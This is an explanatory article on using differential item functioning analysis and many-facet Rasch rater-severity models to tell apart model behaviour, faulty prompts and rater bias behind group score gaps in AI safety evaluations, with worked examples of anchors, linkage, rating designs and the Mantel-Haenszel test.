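# Detecting group-dependent bias in alignment evaluations with differential item functioning and rater-severity models

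## What a score gap between groups can mean

Differential item functioning (DIF) analysis and rater-severity models are statistical methods from educational testing. Examination boards use DIF analysis to find questions that are harder for one group of candidates than for equally able candidates from another group. They use rater-severity models to correct marks for the strictness of the person who gave them. AI researchers have begun to apply such methods to alignment evaluations, the tests that score language models on properties such as refusing harmful requests or giving answers that people prefer. Scores on these tests often differ by dialect, language, rater and the company that built the model, and the methods help researchers work out why.

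Suppose a chatbot receives 100 risky requests in standard American English and the same 100 in African American English. Raters mark 90 replies to the first set as safe and 80 replies to the second. The chatbot may really have given ten more unsafe replies to the second set. Or rewriting ten of the requests may have removed the word that revealed their purpose, so that almost any model would have answered them. Or the replies may have been equally safe, and the raters misjudged ten harmless ones because of the dialect in them. The scores alone can't distinguish these cases. Retraining the chatbot helps only if its behaviour is at fault. Otherwise, the prompts or the ratings need fixing.

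An *item* is one scored unit of the evaluation, here a single request. The *construct* is the property that a score should measure, here the safety of a reply. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, describes a construct as a general attribute that evaluators can't observe directly, so they approach it through items that depend on it. A *rater* is the person or model that assigns the score, and a model that rates is an *LLM judge*.

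### Evidence for each explanation

Models do behave differently by dialect. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two open-weight models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, to complete 2,219 sentence openings about gender, race, religion and politics. For the dialect comparison, they changed only the instruction in front of each opening. When that instruction was in African American English or Singapore English, refusals fell almost to zero and the replies were less sanitized, especially on politics and religion. However, the openings came from Wikipedia, so refusing was not clearly the safe response. They also used only one fixed instruction per dialect (the African American English one began with "Yo"), so some of the effect may come from the wording of that instruction.

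Faulty items are easiest to see in translation. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, ran 61 model configurations on MultiJail, a set of 315 jailbreak prompts in ten languages. For each prompt, they estimated how much harder it was in a given language than the model's general safety and the language's general effect would predict. Native speakers confirmed that severe mistranslations caused some of the largest of these differences, although translation quality explained only about 1% of their variation overall. An item's scoring rule can also measure something besides the construct. *AfriGuard* (2026), a study of refusals in African languages, cautions against scoring refusal without scoring language quality, because badly generated text can look like a failure to assist. A model may then look safer in a language simply because it writes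 that language badly, which would hide a real gap.

Rater bias is the oldest explanation for a score gap between groups. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of the evidence on automated moderation, describes a 2019 study in which Sap and colleagues trained classifiers on human toxicity labels. The classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive. When the researchers told annotators the likely dialect of a tweet, the annotators called it offensive significantly less often. The text had not changed, so at least part of the gap came from the rating.

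Automated raters can also treat groups differently. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, rewrote prompts for image generators into five English dialects and passed them to safety filters, which act as the raters here. One filter, NSFW-T, wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in standard English and 32.4% in African American English. On the 2,216 toxic prompts, African American English raised the share that NSFW-T flagged from about 72% to 88% but lowered the share that OpenAI's moderation service flagged from 30% to 27%, so auditors using different filters would have reached opposite conclusions about the direction of the gap. The researchers also translated the dialect prompts back into standard English and found almost no change in toxicity or meaning, which makes faulty items an unlikely cause. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) documents a related bias against African American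 English in reward models, which score answers during training. Haq and Saldías, summarising that work, put the average loss of accuracy at 4%.

### The Rasch model

Each explanation has a counterpart in a simple equation. The Rasch model gives every examinee (here, the AI model under test) a level on the construct, and gives every item a difficulty. If p is the probability of a pass, here a safe reply, then

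log(p / (1 − p)) = level − difficulty.

The left-hand side is the natural logarithm of the odds, called the *logit* of p. The model's levels and difficulties are also measured in logits. A probability of 0.5 is 0 logits, 0.8 is 1.39 and 0.9 is 2.20. The chatbot's fall from 90% to 80% is therefore a drop of 0.81 logits, twice the drop from 55% to 45%, though both are ten-point drops on a leaderboard.

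Suppose the chatbot has level 1 and a request has difficulty 0. The log-odds of a safe reply are then 1 − 0 = 1 logit, so the odds are e¹, or about 2.72 to 1, and the probability is 2.72 / 3.72 = 0.73. Now suppose that replies to the same request in African American English are rated safe only half the time, which is 0 logits. The chatbot's level could have fallen from 1 to 0, or the request's difficulty could have risen from 0 to 1. The many-facet Rasch model also subtracts a term for each rater's severity, so the log-odds would also be 0 if the chatbot and the request were unchanged but the rater of the dialect replies were one logit more severe.

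A pattern across many items and raters can sometimes show what caused a score gap, which a single pass rate cannot. A chatbot whose level has dropped loses the same number of logits on every item. A flawed prompt lowers the pass rate on that prompt for every model, and a severe rater lowers the ratings of everything they score. But if dialect made every prompt harder by the same amount, the data would look the same as if every model had become less safe. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) faces this problem with translated benchmarks, because the usual methods start by matching groups on their level, and the language of the test itself shifts that level.

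Anyone who reports a mean score already relies on the Rasch model. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* proves that the Rasch model must hold if the chance of a pass depends only on the difference between the AI model's level and the item's difficulty, and if the number of passes carries all the information about the level. When two AI models answer the same item, the item's difficulty cancels, and the ratio of their odds of passing depends only on their levels. An AI model at level 1 has 2.72 times the odds of one at level 0, on easy and hard items alike. The difficulty no longer cancels when a request has one difficulty in standard English and another in dialect, or when lenient raters scored one version and severe raters the other.

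### Impact, DIF and bias

*Impact* is a difference between groups in the construct itself. If the chatbot really is less safe with users who write in African American English, the gap is impact, and a good benchmark ought to show it. *Differential item functioning* is a difference in the chance of passing an item that remains after matching the groups on the construct. An item is free of DIF when

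P(pass | level, group) = P(pass | level),

so that, once the level is known, the group adds nothing to the prediction. By convention the comparison group is the *reference group*, and the group whose treatment is under scrutiny is the *focal group*.

An evaluator who relies on differences in mean total score to detect bias will raise some false alarms and miss some biased items. *Checking Equity*, a DIF tutorial for biology teachers who write tests, illustrates both problems with two data sets. On the Homeostasis Concept Inventory, a test of how organisms keep their internal state stable, men and women differed significantly in total score although the items showed no bias. In a simulated test, the two groups had exactly the same distribution of total scores, but some items were biased.

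A DIF finding is statistical. Calling the item *biased* also requires arguing that the cause of the difference is irrelevant to the construct. *Checking Equity* describes a Czech medical admission test in which women did better than equally able men on a question about childhood illnesses. Experts attributed this to women in the country spending more time with children. The faculty kept the question because doctors should know about childhood illnesses, however they learned about them.

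An AI safety item can also be fair or biased depending on what it is meant to measure. For example, a request might name a drug by a word common in one dialect, which some models fail to recognise. If the construct is refusing harmful requests from the people who will use the system, the item is fair, because knowing the word is part of the task. If the construct is how a model weighs a danger it has understood, the item is biased, because vocabulary is a nuisance factor. No test statistic can decide between these readings, because they differ on what the score is for. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Is Difference in Measurement Outcome between Groups Differential Responding, Bias or Disparity?*, go further and separate both bias and impact from DIF, because they argue that a claim of either kind needs evidence about the cause.

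Finding no statistical bias doesn't prove that a test is fair. Camilli (2006), in *Test fairness*, points out that many unfair conditions may leave no clear statistical trace. For example, some examinees may find an item insulting and still answer it as well as everyone else. A sound test can also do harm when people use it for a purpose its makers never intended.

### Where the group label attaches

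In a school examination, the group label belongs to the candidate. In AI evaluations, the same models usually answer both the standard English prompts and the dialect ones, so the examinees don't belong to different groups. The label can attach to any of four places in an AI evaluation.

The group label may belong to the model under test. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) treats families of language models as the groups in a test of political ideology. The label may also belong to the prompt, as in the comparisons of dialects and languages above, or to the rater. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites work from 2022 in which annotators with stronger racist beliefs tended to find less toxicity in anti-Black language than other annotators did, and more in African American English. The label may also belong to the people a text is about. The same review describes how words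 for an identity can become false signals of toxicity when they appear too often in the abusive examples used for training.

| The label belongs to | Example | Question | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Its developer | Among models at the same level, does this item favour one developer's models? | A DIF test with models as examinees, such as the Mantel-Haenszel test |
| The prompt | Dialect or language | Is this prompt harder in one version than the general effect of the dialect or language predicts? | DIF analysis of paired versions |
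| The rater | Age, gender or ethnicity | Do raters from one group score the same replies lower? | A many-facet Rasch model, comparing severity between groups of raters |
| The people a text is about | An ethnic or religious group | Does a rater become more severe when the text concerns one group? | A test for differential rater functioning, a change in severity that depends on the group |

Several of these labels can apply to the same study. The 2022 result involves both the rater's beliefs and the dialect of the text, and averaging over all raters would have obscured it. Reporting only that a benchmark "has a racial gap" doesn't identify which row of the table the gap belongs to, and different rows require different data.

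### How the methods reached AI evaluation

Georg Rasch's model, published in 1960 in a book on intelligence and attainment tests, had terms for people and questions but none for judges. John Linacre's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (1989) added them. Linacre, Wright and Lunz (1990) applied the extended model to 287 candidates for certification as histotechnologists, who prepare tissue for the microscope. Each candidate was graded by three of the 15 judges. After the model adjusted for the judges' severity, one candidate with 25 points out of 45 came out equal to another with 33.

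DIF analysis has a political history. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 opened employment tests to legal challenge, and Camilli describes the rule of thumb that regulators adopted: a test has "adverse impact" if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Impact in this legal sense is a raw gap in outcomes, and it only requires the employer to defend the test. Researchers first called their subject "item bias". According to a history by the psychometrician Zumbo, they switched to the more neutral "differential item functioning" because the debate had become so politicised, and the new name also let them distinguish impact from bias. Paul Holland and Howard Wainer used it as the title of their 1993 collection of the methods.

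Language researchers were slow to take up this literature. Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016), in *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*, used item response theory, the family of models that includes Rasch's, to build a test of whether one sentence follows from another. They found that a system with high accuracy did not always score high on the new scale, because the score also depended on which items it got right. Bachmann and colleagues (2024), in *fl-IRT-ing with Psychometrics to Improve NLP Bias Measurement*, proposed using item response theory on bias benchmarks, which measure a model's preference for stereotyped language. They argued that developers should check whether each item separates strongly biased models from mildly biased ones, and reword or delete the items that do not. Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, then applied the theory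 to safety benchmarks, fitting item response models to more than 5,000 questions and 192 language models.

A language model without memory can answer the same question afresh as often as the evaluator likes, which a person who remembers the question cannot do. Zhang and colleagues put every prompt to every configuration ten times. But AI evaluators are short of examinees. *Checking Equity* recommends more than 500 in each group for the most precise of the DIF tests it covers. The 61 configurations in the MultiJail study came from only 16 base models, run at different sampling settings.

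## Designing the data so that the explanations can be told apart

An evaluator can collect a million ratings and still not know whether a model became less safe or the test became harder, because both explanations can predict exactly the same scores. When they do, the evaluator can only choose between them by making an assumption. Poor outputs and severe raters can also produce the same low ratings, but the evaluator can avoid this problem by planning which raters score which outputs.

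### Why DIF needs an anchor

Let each item have one difficulty for the reference group and another for the focal group. For the focal group, the Rasch model is then

log-odds of a pass = focal level − focal difficulty.

Adding a constant c to every focal-group level and every focal-group difficulty leaves every predicted probability unchanged, because (level + c) − (difficulty + c) = level − difficulty. But it raises the focal group's average level by c, and it also raises the DIF on every item by c, because an item's DIF is its focal difficulty minus its reference difficulty. An analyst can therefore move any amount of a score gap between DIF and impact, and the model will fit the data equally well.

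The constant can't change the difference in DIF between two items. If one prompt has 1.0 logit of DIF and another has 0.2, adding c = −0.2 changes these to 0.8 and 0, but the difference is still 0.8. *A Statistical Test for Differential Item Pair Functioning* (Bechger and Maris, 2014) therefore defines DIF for pairs of items instead of single items. The constant also prevents any DIF test from finding a bias that affects every item equally. If a dialect makes every prompt 0.5 logits harder, setting c = −0.5 removes all the DIF and makes the models look 0.5 logits less safe with dialect speakers.

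To identify which items work differently for two groups, an analyst needs an *anchor*, which is one or more items that they assume work the same way for both. Suppose a chatbot answers three prompts many times each, in standard English and in a dialect.

| Prompt | Safe replies, standard English | Safe replies, dialect | With C as the anchor | With A and B as the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | 50% | 1 logit harder in dialect | No change |
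| B | 62% | 38% | 1 logit harder in dialect | No change |
| C | 50% | 50% | No change | 1 logit easier in dialect |
| Chatbot's level | | | Stays at 1 | Falls from 1 to 0 |

Both accounts reproduce all six percentages. If C is the right anchor, the chatbot is as safe as before and prompts A and B need rewriting. If A and B are the right anchor, the chatbot treats dialect speakers worse, and prompt C hides part of the problem.

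Bechger, Maris and Verstralen (2010), in *A Different View on DIF*, constructed a similar case from school arithmetic. Relative to two other questions, a plain subtraction was harder for secondary pupils than for primary pupils. An analyst could anchor on the two other questions, because they were the majority and their difficulty relative to each other was the same in both groups, or on the subtraction, because curriculum experts expected both groups to find it easy. The two analyses fitted the data equally well, but half of the secondary pupils passed with the majority anchor and about 10% with the subtraction anchor.

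Many methods rely on some version of the majority rule. In *Anchor Point Selection*, Strobl, Kopf and colleagues (2021) line up the two groups' difficulties using the Gini index, a measure of inequality from economics, which favours solutions where most of the DIF is in a few items. Purification, in which the analyst repeatedly drops flagged items from the anchor and tests again, also works best when most items are free of DIF. But there may be no majority. Bechger and colleagues compared 424 twelve-year-olds who took a 15-item intelligence test on a computer with 572 who took it on paper. The items looked identical in both formats, but they fell into clusters of seven, five and three items whose difficulties had shifted relative to each other. Any of the three clusters could serve as an anchor. Bechger and colleagues ask analysts to state the rule they used to choose one, so that readers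 can decide whether they agree with it.

The majority rule is especially doubtful for dialect benchmarks because one translator or program often writes all the dialect prompts, so the same mistake can affect most of them. Choosing the anchor before collecting the data is safer. The anchor could be, for example, a set of prompts that several native speakers translated independently and agreed on. The analyst can then repeat the analysis with another defensible anchor and report how much the result changes.

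### Why severity needs linkage

The same algebra applies to raters. Leave prompt difficulty aside and write

log-odds of a pass = quality − severity,

where a pass means that the rater called the reply safe, so severe raters pass fewer replies. Systems A and B both have quality 1. Raters with severity −0.5 score all of A's replies, and raters with severity 0.7 score all of B's. A's log-odds are 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so it passes 82% of the time. B's are 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, so it passes 57% of the time. Before rounding, the gap is 24.3 points, and none of it comes from quality.

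Two groups of raters with the same severity, 0.1, would also produce these pass rates if A had quality 1.6 and B had quality 0.4. In general, adding the same amount c to B's quality and to the severity of B's raters doesn't change any prediction. Each group of raters could instead score half of each system's replies.

| | Raters with severity −0.5 | Raters with severity 0.7 | All ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
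| System A | 82% | 57% | 70% |
| System B | 82% | 57% | 70% |

The gap between the systems disappears, and the raters now differ by 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2 logits within each row.

A smaller overlap also works, but less precisely. Suppose the lenient raters score all of A's replies and only 100 of B's, which the severe raters also score. Of those 100 replies, the lenient raters pass about 82 and the severe raters about 57, which again puts the difference in severity at 1.2 logits. The 95% margin of error is about ±0.64 logits, but it shrinks to ±0.20 with 1,000 shared replies. This overlap in who rated what is called *linkage*.

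Linkage can't reveal a bias that all the raters share, however many raters there are. If every rater is 0.5 logits more severe towards replies in African American English, the scores look the same as if those replies were 0.5 logits worse. To tell these apart, the evaluator needs replies of known quality in both dialects, or an experiment like the one by Sap and colleagues, who changed what annotators knew about a tweet without changing its text.

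If a model has one severity term for each rater and another for the rater's group, the ratings can't separate the two without further constraints, because adding c to the group's term and subtracting c from every member's leaves the model's predictions unchanged. Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, a page of the manual for Facets, a program that fits many-facet Rasch models, describes this problem for students and their gender. One of its solutions is to estimate a single value for each person and then average those values by group.

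### What the rating designs cost

*Judging Plans and Facets* (Linacre, 1997) compares three plans for marking 32 students who each wrote three essays, with 12 judges available. Having every judge mark every essay requires 1,152 ratings. A rotating plan with some overlap requires 180. The smallest plan requires 96, one per essay, and still links all the judges because each student's three essays go to three different judges, but its estimates are less precise.

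AI evaluators can copy the smallest plan by treating each system as a student and its replies as the essays. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for fairness evaluations of language models, offers a realistic example, with 7,200 replies from 12 systems and two raters per reply. At 25 judgments an hour, the rating takes 576 hours. The table below applies the same speed to other ways of rating those replies, assuming 12 raters share the work.

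| Who rates what | Judgments | Hours | What an analyst can estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each rater scores a different system | 7,200 | 288 | Differences between one system's replies, but neither system quality nor rater severity |
| Each rater scores 50 replies from every system | 7,200 | 288 | The quality of each system and the severity of each rater |
| The same, plus 60 replies that everyone scores | 7,860 | 314 | The same, with a direct comparison of raters on identical replies |
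| Two raters per reply, in changing pairs | 14,400 | 576 | The same, with a check on every individual reply |
| Every rater scores every reply | 86,400 | 3,456 | All of these, with the smallest errors |

Shuffling the replies before giving them to raters takes no extra work and makes an otherwise useless comparison usable. This is enough for claims about whole systems, but if a single reply gets a surprising score, nobody can tell whether the reply or the rater was unusual, because only one person rated it.

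The 60 shared replies add only 26 hours. DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat (2023), in *Many-Facet Rasch Designs*, recommend such a set when most examinees get a single rating, and found that errors were smallest when all raters scored the same set. When every examinee had two raters, the pattern of pairs mattered little. The pairs still have to change, because fixed pairs who each rated their own systems would form six disconnected groups. *Item response theory model highlighting rating scale of a rubric*, a study of clinical examinations, advises giving each examinee at least two raters and changing the combinations several times.

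The right size for the shared set depends on the rest of the design. *Determining the influence of different linking patterns* compared groups of medical examiners through videos that all of them had scored. Corrections based on two videos correlated at 0.85 with corrections based on four, and the choice of the two videos also mattered. *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model* (Uto, 2020) simulated the harder task of putting a new round of testing on the same scale as an earlier one. An AI lab faces this task when it evaluates its next model with partly new raters and prompts.

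Uto found that about two shared raters and two shared tasks were enough with 100 examinees when every rater scored everything. When 80% of the possible ratings were missing, it took about six shared raters and tasks in total. With 1,000 examinees, the total rose to 10, and to 12 when 90% of ratings were missing. If some of the shared raters or tasks had changed in the meantime, it took one or two more.

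### Finding gaps in the linkage

A disjoint design is easy to miss because the software still prints an estimate for everyone. When Facets finds groups of people with no link between them, it labels them as subsets. In the manual's example, students 1 and 2 are in the same subset, so the 2.34-logit difference between them is meaningful. Student 11 is in another subset, so the 0.54 logits separating that student from student 1, who appears higher, are arbitrary. The Winsteps manual describes such output as one of infinitely many equally likely solutions. It suggests running made-up ratings in the planned layout through the program before anyone starts work, and analysing the real ratings as they arrive, while there is still time to reassign people.

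Linkage can also break when an analyst filters the data. In *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency*, a study of a British examination for doctors, the full set of 142,030 marks was linked, but the marks from just two consecutive rounds of the exam fell into 19 disjoint subsets. An AI evaluator who keeps only the dialect prompts, or only the ratings by women, should therefore check the linkage again.

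Shared replies help only if raters use both ends of the scale. A rater who marks every reply safe has no finite severity estimate, because the observed odds of a safe rating are infinite. Safety evaluations are prone to this because good systems rarely produce unsafe replies, so the shared set should include some replies that are clearly unsafe and some that are hard to judge.

If the ratings have already been collected and the design was disjoint, the analyst can only add an assumption. *Juggling Judging Ambiguity* (Linacre, 1991) considers trainees rated only by their own supervisors and suggests analysing the data twice, first assuming that the supervisors are equally strict and then that the groups of trainees are equally able. In the example of systems A and B, the first analysis would give a quality gap of 1.2 logits and the second would give a severity gap of 1.2 logits. Assuming equal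 quality is reasonable if the evaluator split one system's replies between the rater groups at random, but it can't help decide which of two systems is safer because it assumes they are equally safe.

### When people rate only their own prompts

Some projects ask participants to write their own prompts and then rate the replies. This shows what people want from a chatbot, but it makes differences between raters hard to interpret. With prompts in the model,

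log-odds of a pass = quality − difficulty − severity.

If participants rate only the replies to their own prompts, the ratings can't separate the difficulty of the prompts from the severity of the participants. An analyst could add any constant c to the difficulty of all of one participant's prompts and subtract c from that participant's severity without changing the predicted ratings. If participants in one country give lower ratings, they may be stricter, or they may have written harder prompts, such as questions about elections rather than requests for recipes.

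*Subset connectedness* describes a similar case, in which students choose among five tasks and each does only one, so a high mark may mean an able student or an easy task. In Linacre's 1997 note, one panel of judges rates the boys and another rates the girls, and the remedy is to switch some judges between the panels. In a chatbot study, each participant could also rate 20 conversations that other people wrote. The analyst could use those ratings to estimate how severe each participant is, and then how difficult that participant's own prompts were. This assumes that participants are as severe with other people's conversations as with their own, which the evaluator can test by having others rate some participants' prompts too.

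Comparisons between systems remain valid without this step, as long as each prompt goes to both systems. The author's severity and the prompt's difficulty are the same for both replies, so they cancel out.

### How many raters and models

For robust estimates, Winsteps' *Judging Plans and Experimental Designs* recommends 30 observations of each element, such as a rater or a system, and at least 10 of each category on the scale. The second number is harder to reach in safety work. If raters call 1% of replies unsafe, it takes about 1,000 ratings to get 10 in the unsafe category.

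Reliable comparisons between groups of raters require more people than many projects employ. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) examined how many raters per item an evaluator needs for a dependable significance test. For one measure on DICES, a set of safety ratings of chatbot conversations, the best number was 40 when the researchers ignored how each rater behaved across items, and 100 when they modelled that behaviour.

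Tests on items are limited mainly by the number of models, since a benchmark may have thousands of questions but only a few dozen models to answer them. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested how this affects estimates of item difficulty and model ability. They simulated answers under 18,000 conditions, using realistic values taken from six widely used benchmarks, and then tried to recover these known values with four estimation methods: marginal maximum likelihood, Markov chain Monte Carlo, variational inference and a neural network.

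The classical methods sometimes could not handle large benchmarks, and those that could gave unreliable item estimates and rankings when there were few models or their abilities were not normally distributed. Real sets of models are often small and split into a strong cluster and a weak one, with little in between. A DIF test is especially vulnerable to these problems because it requires a reliable difficulty estimate for each item in each group, and splitting 60 models by developer may leave ten in a group.

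Those ten models may amount to fewer than ten independent observations. The Rasch model assumes that once an analyst knows a model's level and an item's difficulty, other models' answers add no information about how that model will answer. Models from one developer often share a base model, training data and refusal training, so they can fail on the same item for the same reason. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, analysed 1,000 open-weight models from a public leaderboard and found 869 distinct checkpoints and only 50 combinations of model family and size. When they split the models at random into halves, the item difficulties from the two halves correlated at 0.99. This suggests that the difficulties are stable for models like these, but close relatives will have landed in both halves, so the result is weaker evidence that the difficulties would hold for a new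 family.

A standard formula shows the effect of such overlap. If n examinees have an average correlation r with one another, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Suppose ten models from one developer have a correlation of 0.3 that level and difficulty don't explain. They then count as 10 / 3.7, or 2.7 models. The formula also applies to panels of LLM judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges whose errors correlated at 0.39 on average were worth 2.2 independent ones.

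Sampling the same model repeatedly adds even less. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.91 between the errors of two draws from the same model when models made rough numerical estimates. By the formula, 30 draws are equivalent to 1.1 independent ones. Repeated sampling is useful for measuring precisely how often a model passes an item, but it doesn't add new examinees.

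The evidence on whether developers are the right unit is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models' errors were more alike when the models shared a developer or base architecture, and also when both were accurate. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), a study of 17 models that answer questions about images, the correlation between two models' results was 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. Much of the correlation across families may be harmless, since all models do worse on hard questions and the Rasch model accounts for that. The extra correlation within families is harder to explain by question difficulty, because every pair answered the same questions.

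Yet the study of numerical estimates found no clear difference between same-family pairs and other pairs. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a judge from Google's Gemma family and a large one from Alibaba's Qwen family made more similar errors than two Qwen judges of different sizes. Models from different developers therefore cannot be assumed independent either. It is safest to estimate the correlations that remain after fitting the statistical model, and to compute margins of error by resampling whole base models instead of single checkpoints. If only one base model's descendants fail an item, that is weak evidence about the developer's models in general.

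### Stating the statistical model

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., NIST AI 800-3, 2026) addresses part of this problem by distinguishing *benchmark accuracy*, a system's performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, from *generalized accuracy*, its performance on all the similar questions the benchmark might have included. Two systems can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second. For example, one chatbot may clearly be less safe than another on 100 particular dialect prompts, while the evidence that it is less safe on such prompts in general is weak.

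Keller and colleagues recommend considering generalized linear mixed models for estimating generalized accuracy. These are regressions in which some effects, such as item difficulties, come from a common distribution. A Rasch model that treats its items this way is one example. Adding a severity term for each rater gives a many-facet Rasch model, and letting difficulties vary by group gives a model of DIF. In tests with 22 language models on three benchmarks, the mixed models usually gave narrower margins of error than averaging the scores, but they require more assumptions.

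NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, advises evaluators to adopt a statistical model explicitly and disclose its assumptions. For a comparison between groups, those assumptions include the anchor and the links between raters. The summary also reports that on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the language models, so expert opinion may be an unreliable way to choose anchors. Native speakers, for example, can confirm that two prompts mean the same thing, but they may not know whether the prompts are equally hard for a model.

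### What to record

Most of these analyses need the individual ratings, and an average score can't replace them. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a science of AI evaluation depends on item-level data. For group comparisons, each rating should carry the following information:

- A code for the rater that stays the same throughout the project. Without it, nobody can estimate severity or check linkage.
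- The rater's demographics, such as age, gender, ethnicity, first language and dialects, in the rater's own description. Broad categories that an analyst assigns later may hide the group that matters.
- The order and time of the rating. Raters can become stricter or more lenient as they work, and *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* estimates such changes.
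- The exact version of the prompt, its dialect or language, who or what wrote it, and a code that connects it to its counterpart in the other version.
- For an LLM judge, the model version, the full judging prompt and the sampling settings. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, treat stability under changes to the prompt as part of a judge's reliability, so a reworded prompt may amount to a new rater.
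- The version of the system under test, its developer, its base model and its sampling settings, so that an analyst can recognise close relatives.
- How the evaluator assigned the reply to the rater, including any replies that the rater skipped. If raters could choose what to score, differences in severity may partly reflect their choices.

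## Testing single items for differences between matched groups

To test an item for DIF, an analyst gives every examinee a matching score, usually the total on the benchmark, and compares how often the two groups pass the item at each score. The matching score serves as an anchor because the analyst assumes that equal scores mean equal levels of the measured trait in both groups. Wallin and Huang (2026), in their review *Differential Item Functioning*, warn that the comparison can mislead if several items in the score have DIF. The basic tests use the matching score unchanged, while later methods try to remove items with DIF from it or do without it.

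### The Mantel-Haenszel procedure

Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published this procedure in 1959 for studies of disease, and Paul Holland and Dorothy Thayer adapted it to test questions in 1988. Suppose 120 closed models (the reference group) and 120 open-weight models (the focal group) answer a safety benchmark, and the analyst wants to check one request. Few evaluations include this many models, but round numbers keep the arithmetic simple.

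1. Sort the models into bands by matching score. Here there are three bands, with 40 models from each group in each.
2. In each band, count the reference models that pass (A) and fail (B) and the focal models that pass (C) and fail (D). Their sum is N.
3. In each band, calculate A × D / N and B × C / N.
4. Add up each quantity over the bands and divide the first sum by the second. The result is the common odds ratio, α.
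5. Test whether α differs from 1 by more than chance would explain.
6. Convert α to the scale that testing companies use: MH D-DIF = −2.35 ln α.

| Band | Reference passes | Focal passes | A × D / N | B × C / N | Reference passes expected without DIF | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 of 40 | 10 of 40 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 15 | 4.75 |
| Middle | 30 of 40 | 20 of 40 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 25 | 4.75 |
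| High | 36 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 33 | 2.92 |
| Sum | 86 | 60 | 19.5 | 6.5 | 73 | 12.42 |

The common odds ratio is 19.5 / 6.5 = 3. Among models with similar totals, closed models have three times the odds of answering this request safely.

For the significance test, the analyst works out how many reference models would pass if the group made no difference. In the low band, 30 of the 80 models pass and half of the 80 are reference models, so the expected number is 15. Over all bands it is 73, but 86 pass. The variance in each band is the product of the two group sizes, the passes and the fails, divided by N²(N − 1). The test statistic is

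(|86 − 73| − 0.5)² / 12.42 = 12.6,

where the 0.5 is a correction for using a smooth curve to approximate whole numbers. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 in 5% of cases, and a value of 12.6 in about 0.04%.

MH D-DIF is −2.35 × ln 3 = −2.58. A negative value means the item is harder for the focal group than for matched members of the reference group. Programs differ in which group's odds they put in the numerator of the odds ratio, so it helps to check the sign against the raw pass rates.

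Both groups might pass a second request equally often within each band, even though more of the closed models are in the high band.

| Band | Pass rate in both groups | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 10 | 60 |
| Middle | 50% | 30 | 30 |
| High | 80% | 60 | 10 |
| Overall pass rate | | 65% | 35% |

The odds ratio is 1 in every band, so the common odds ratio is 1, MH D-DIF is 0, and the whole gap is impact. The gap is still larger than the raw gap on the first request, which 72% of the closed models and 50% of the open-weight ones passed. An evaluator who ranked items by raw gap to find bad ones would have wrongly picked this request over the first.

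### Size classes and sample size

With enough data, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. Educational Testing Service (ETS), a US testing organisation, therefore classifies items by both size and significance. Zieky (2003), in *A DIF Primer*, gives the rules:

- **A (little or no DIF):** MH D-DIF is not significantly different from 0, or its absolute value is below 1.0.
- **B (small to moderate):** everything that is in neither A nor C.
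- **C (large):** the absolute value is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1.0.

One logit is 2.35 units of MH D-DIF, so the boundaries of 1.0 and 1.5 correspond to 0.43 and 0.64 logits, or odds ratios of about 1.5 and 1.9. The MH D-DIF of the first request above has a standard error of 0.71 and a 95% interval from −3.97 to −1.19. The whole interval is below −1.0, so the item is in class C. Test assemblers at ETS may use such an item only if the test specifications require it, and they must document why its DIF is not unfair.

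Large DIF is rare on school tests that experts have screened for fairness. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (Maeda and Lu, 2025) examined 42,176 items from US state assessments. In the comparison of girls and boys, about 6% of the items reached the boundary of 1.0 or its equivalent for multi-category scores, and only 1.2% reached 1.5.

The significance rule matters a lot when samples are very large or very small. *An Adjustment for Sample Size in DIF Analysis* (Tristán, 2006) describes a 21-item test that 21,820 people took. By significance alone, 20 items showed gender DIF in the full sample, but only five did in a subsample of 250 women and 250 men.

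AI evaluations usually have the opposite problem, too few models. For example, *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of the safety benchmark HarmBench, includes 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models. In a comparison of groups this size, the standard error of the log odds ratio is smallest when half of each group passes the item, and even then it is √(4/21 + 4/11) = 0.74 logits. An item leaves class A only if its DIF is at least about twice that, which means an odds ratio of at least 4.4. The request with an odds ratio of 3, which was in class C with 240 models, would now be in class A. In a small evaluation, an item may therefore be in class A only because there were too few models to detect its DIF.

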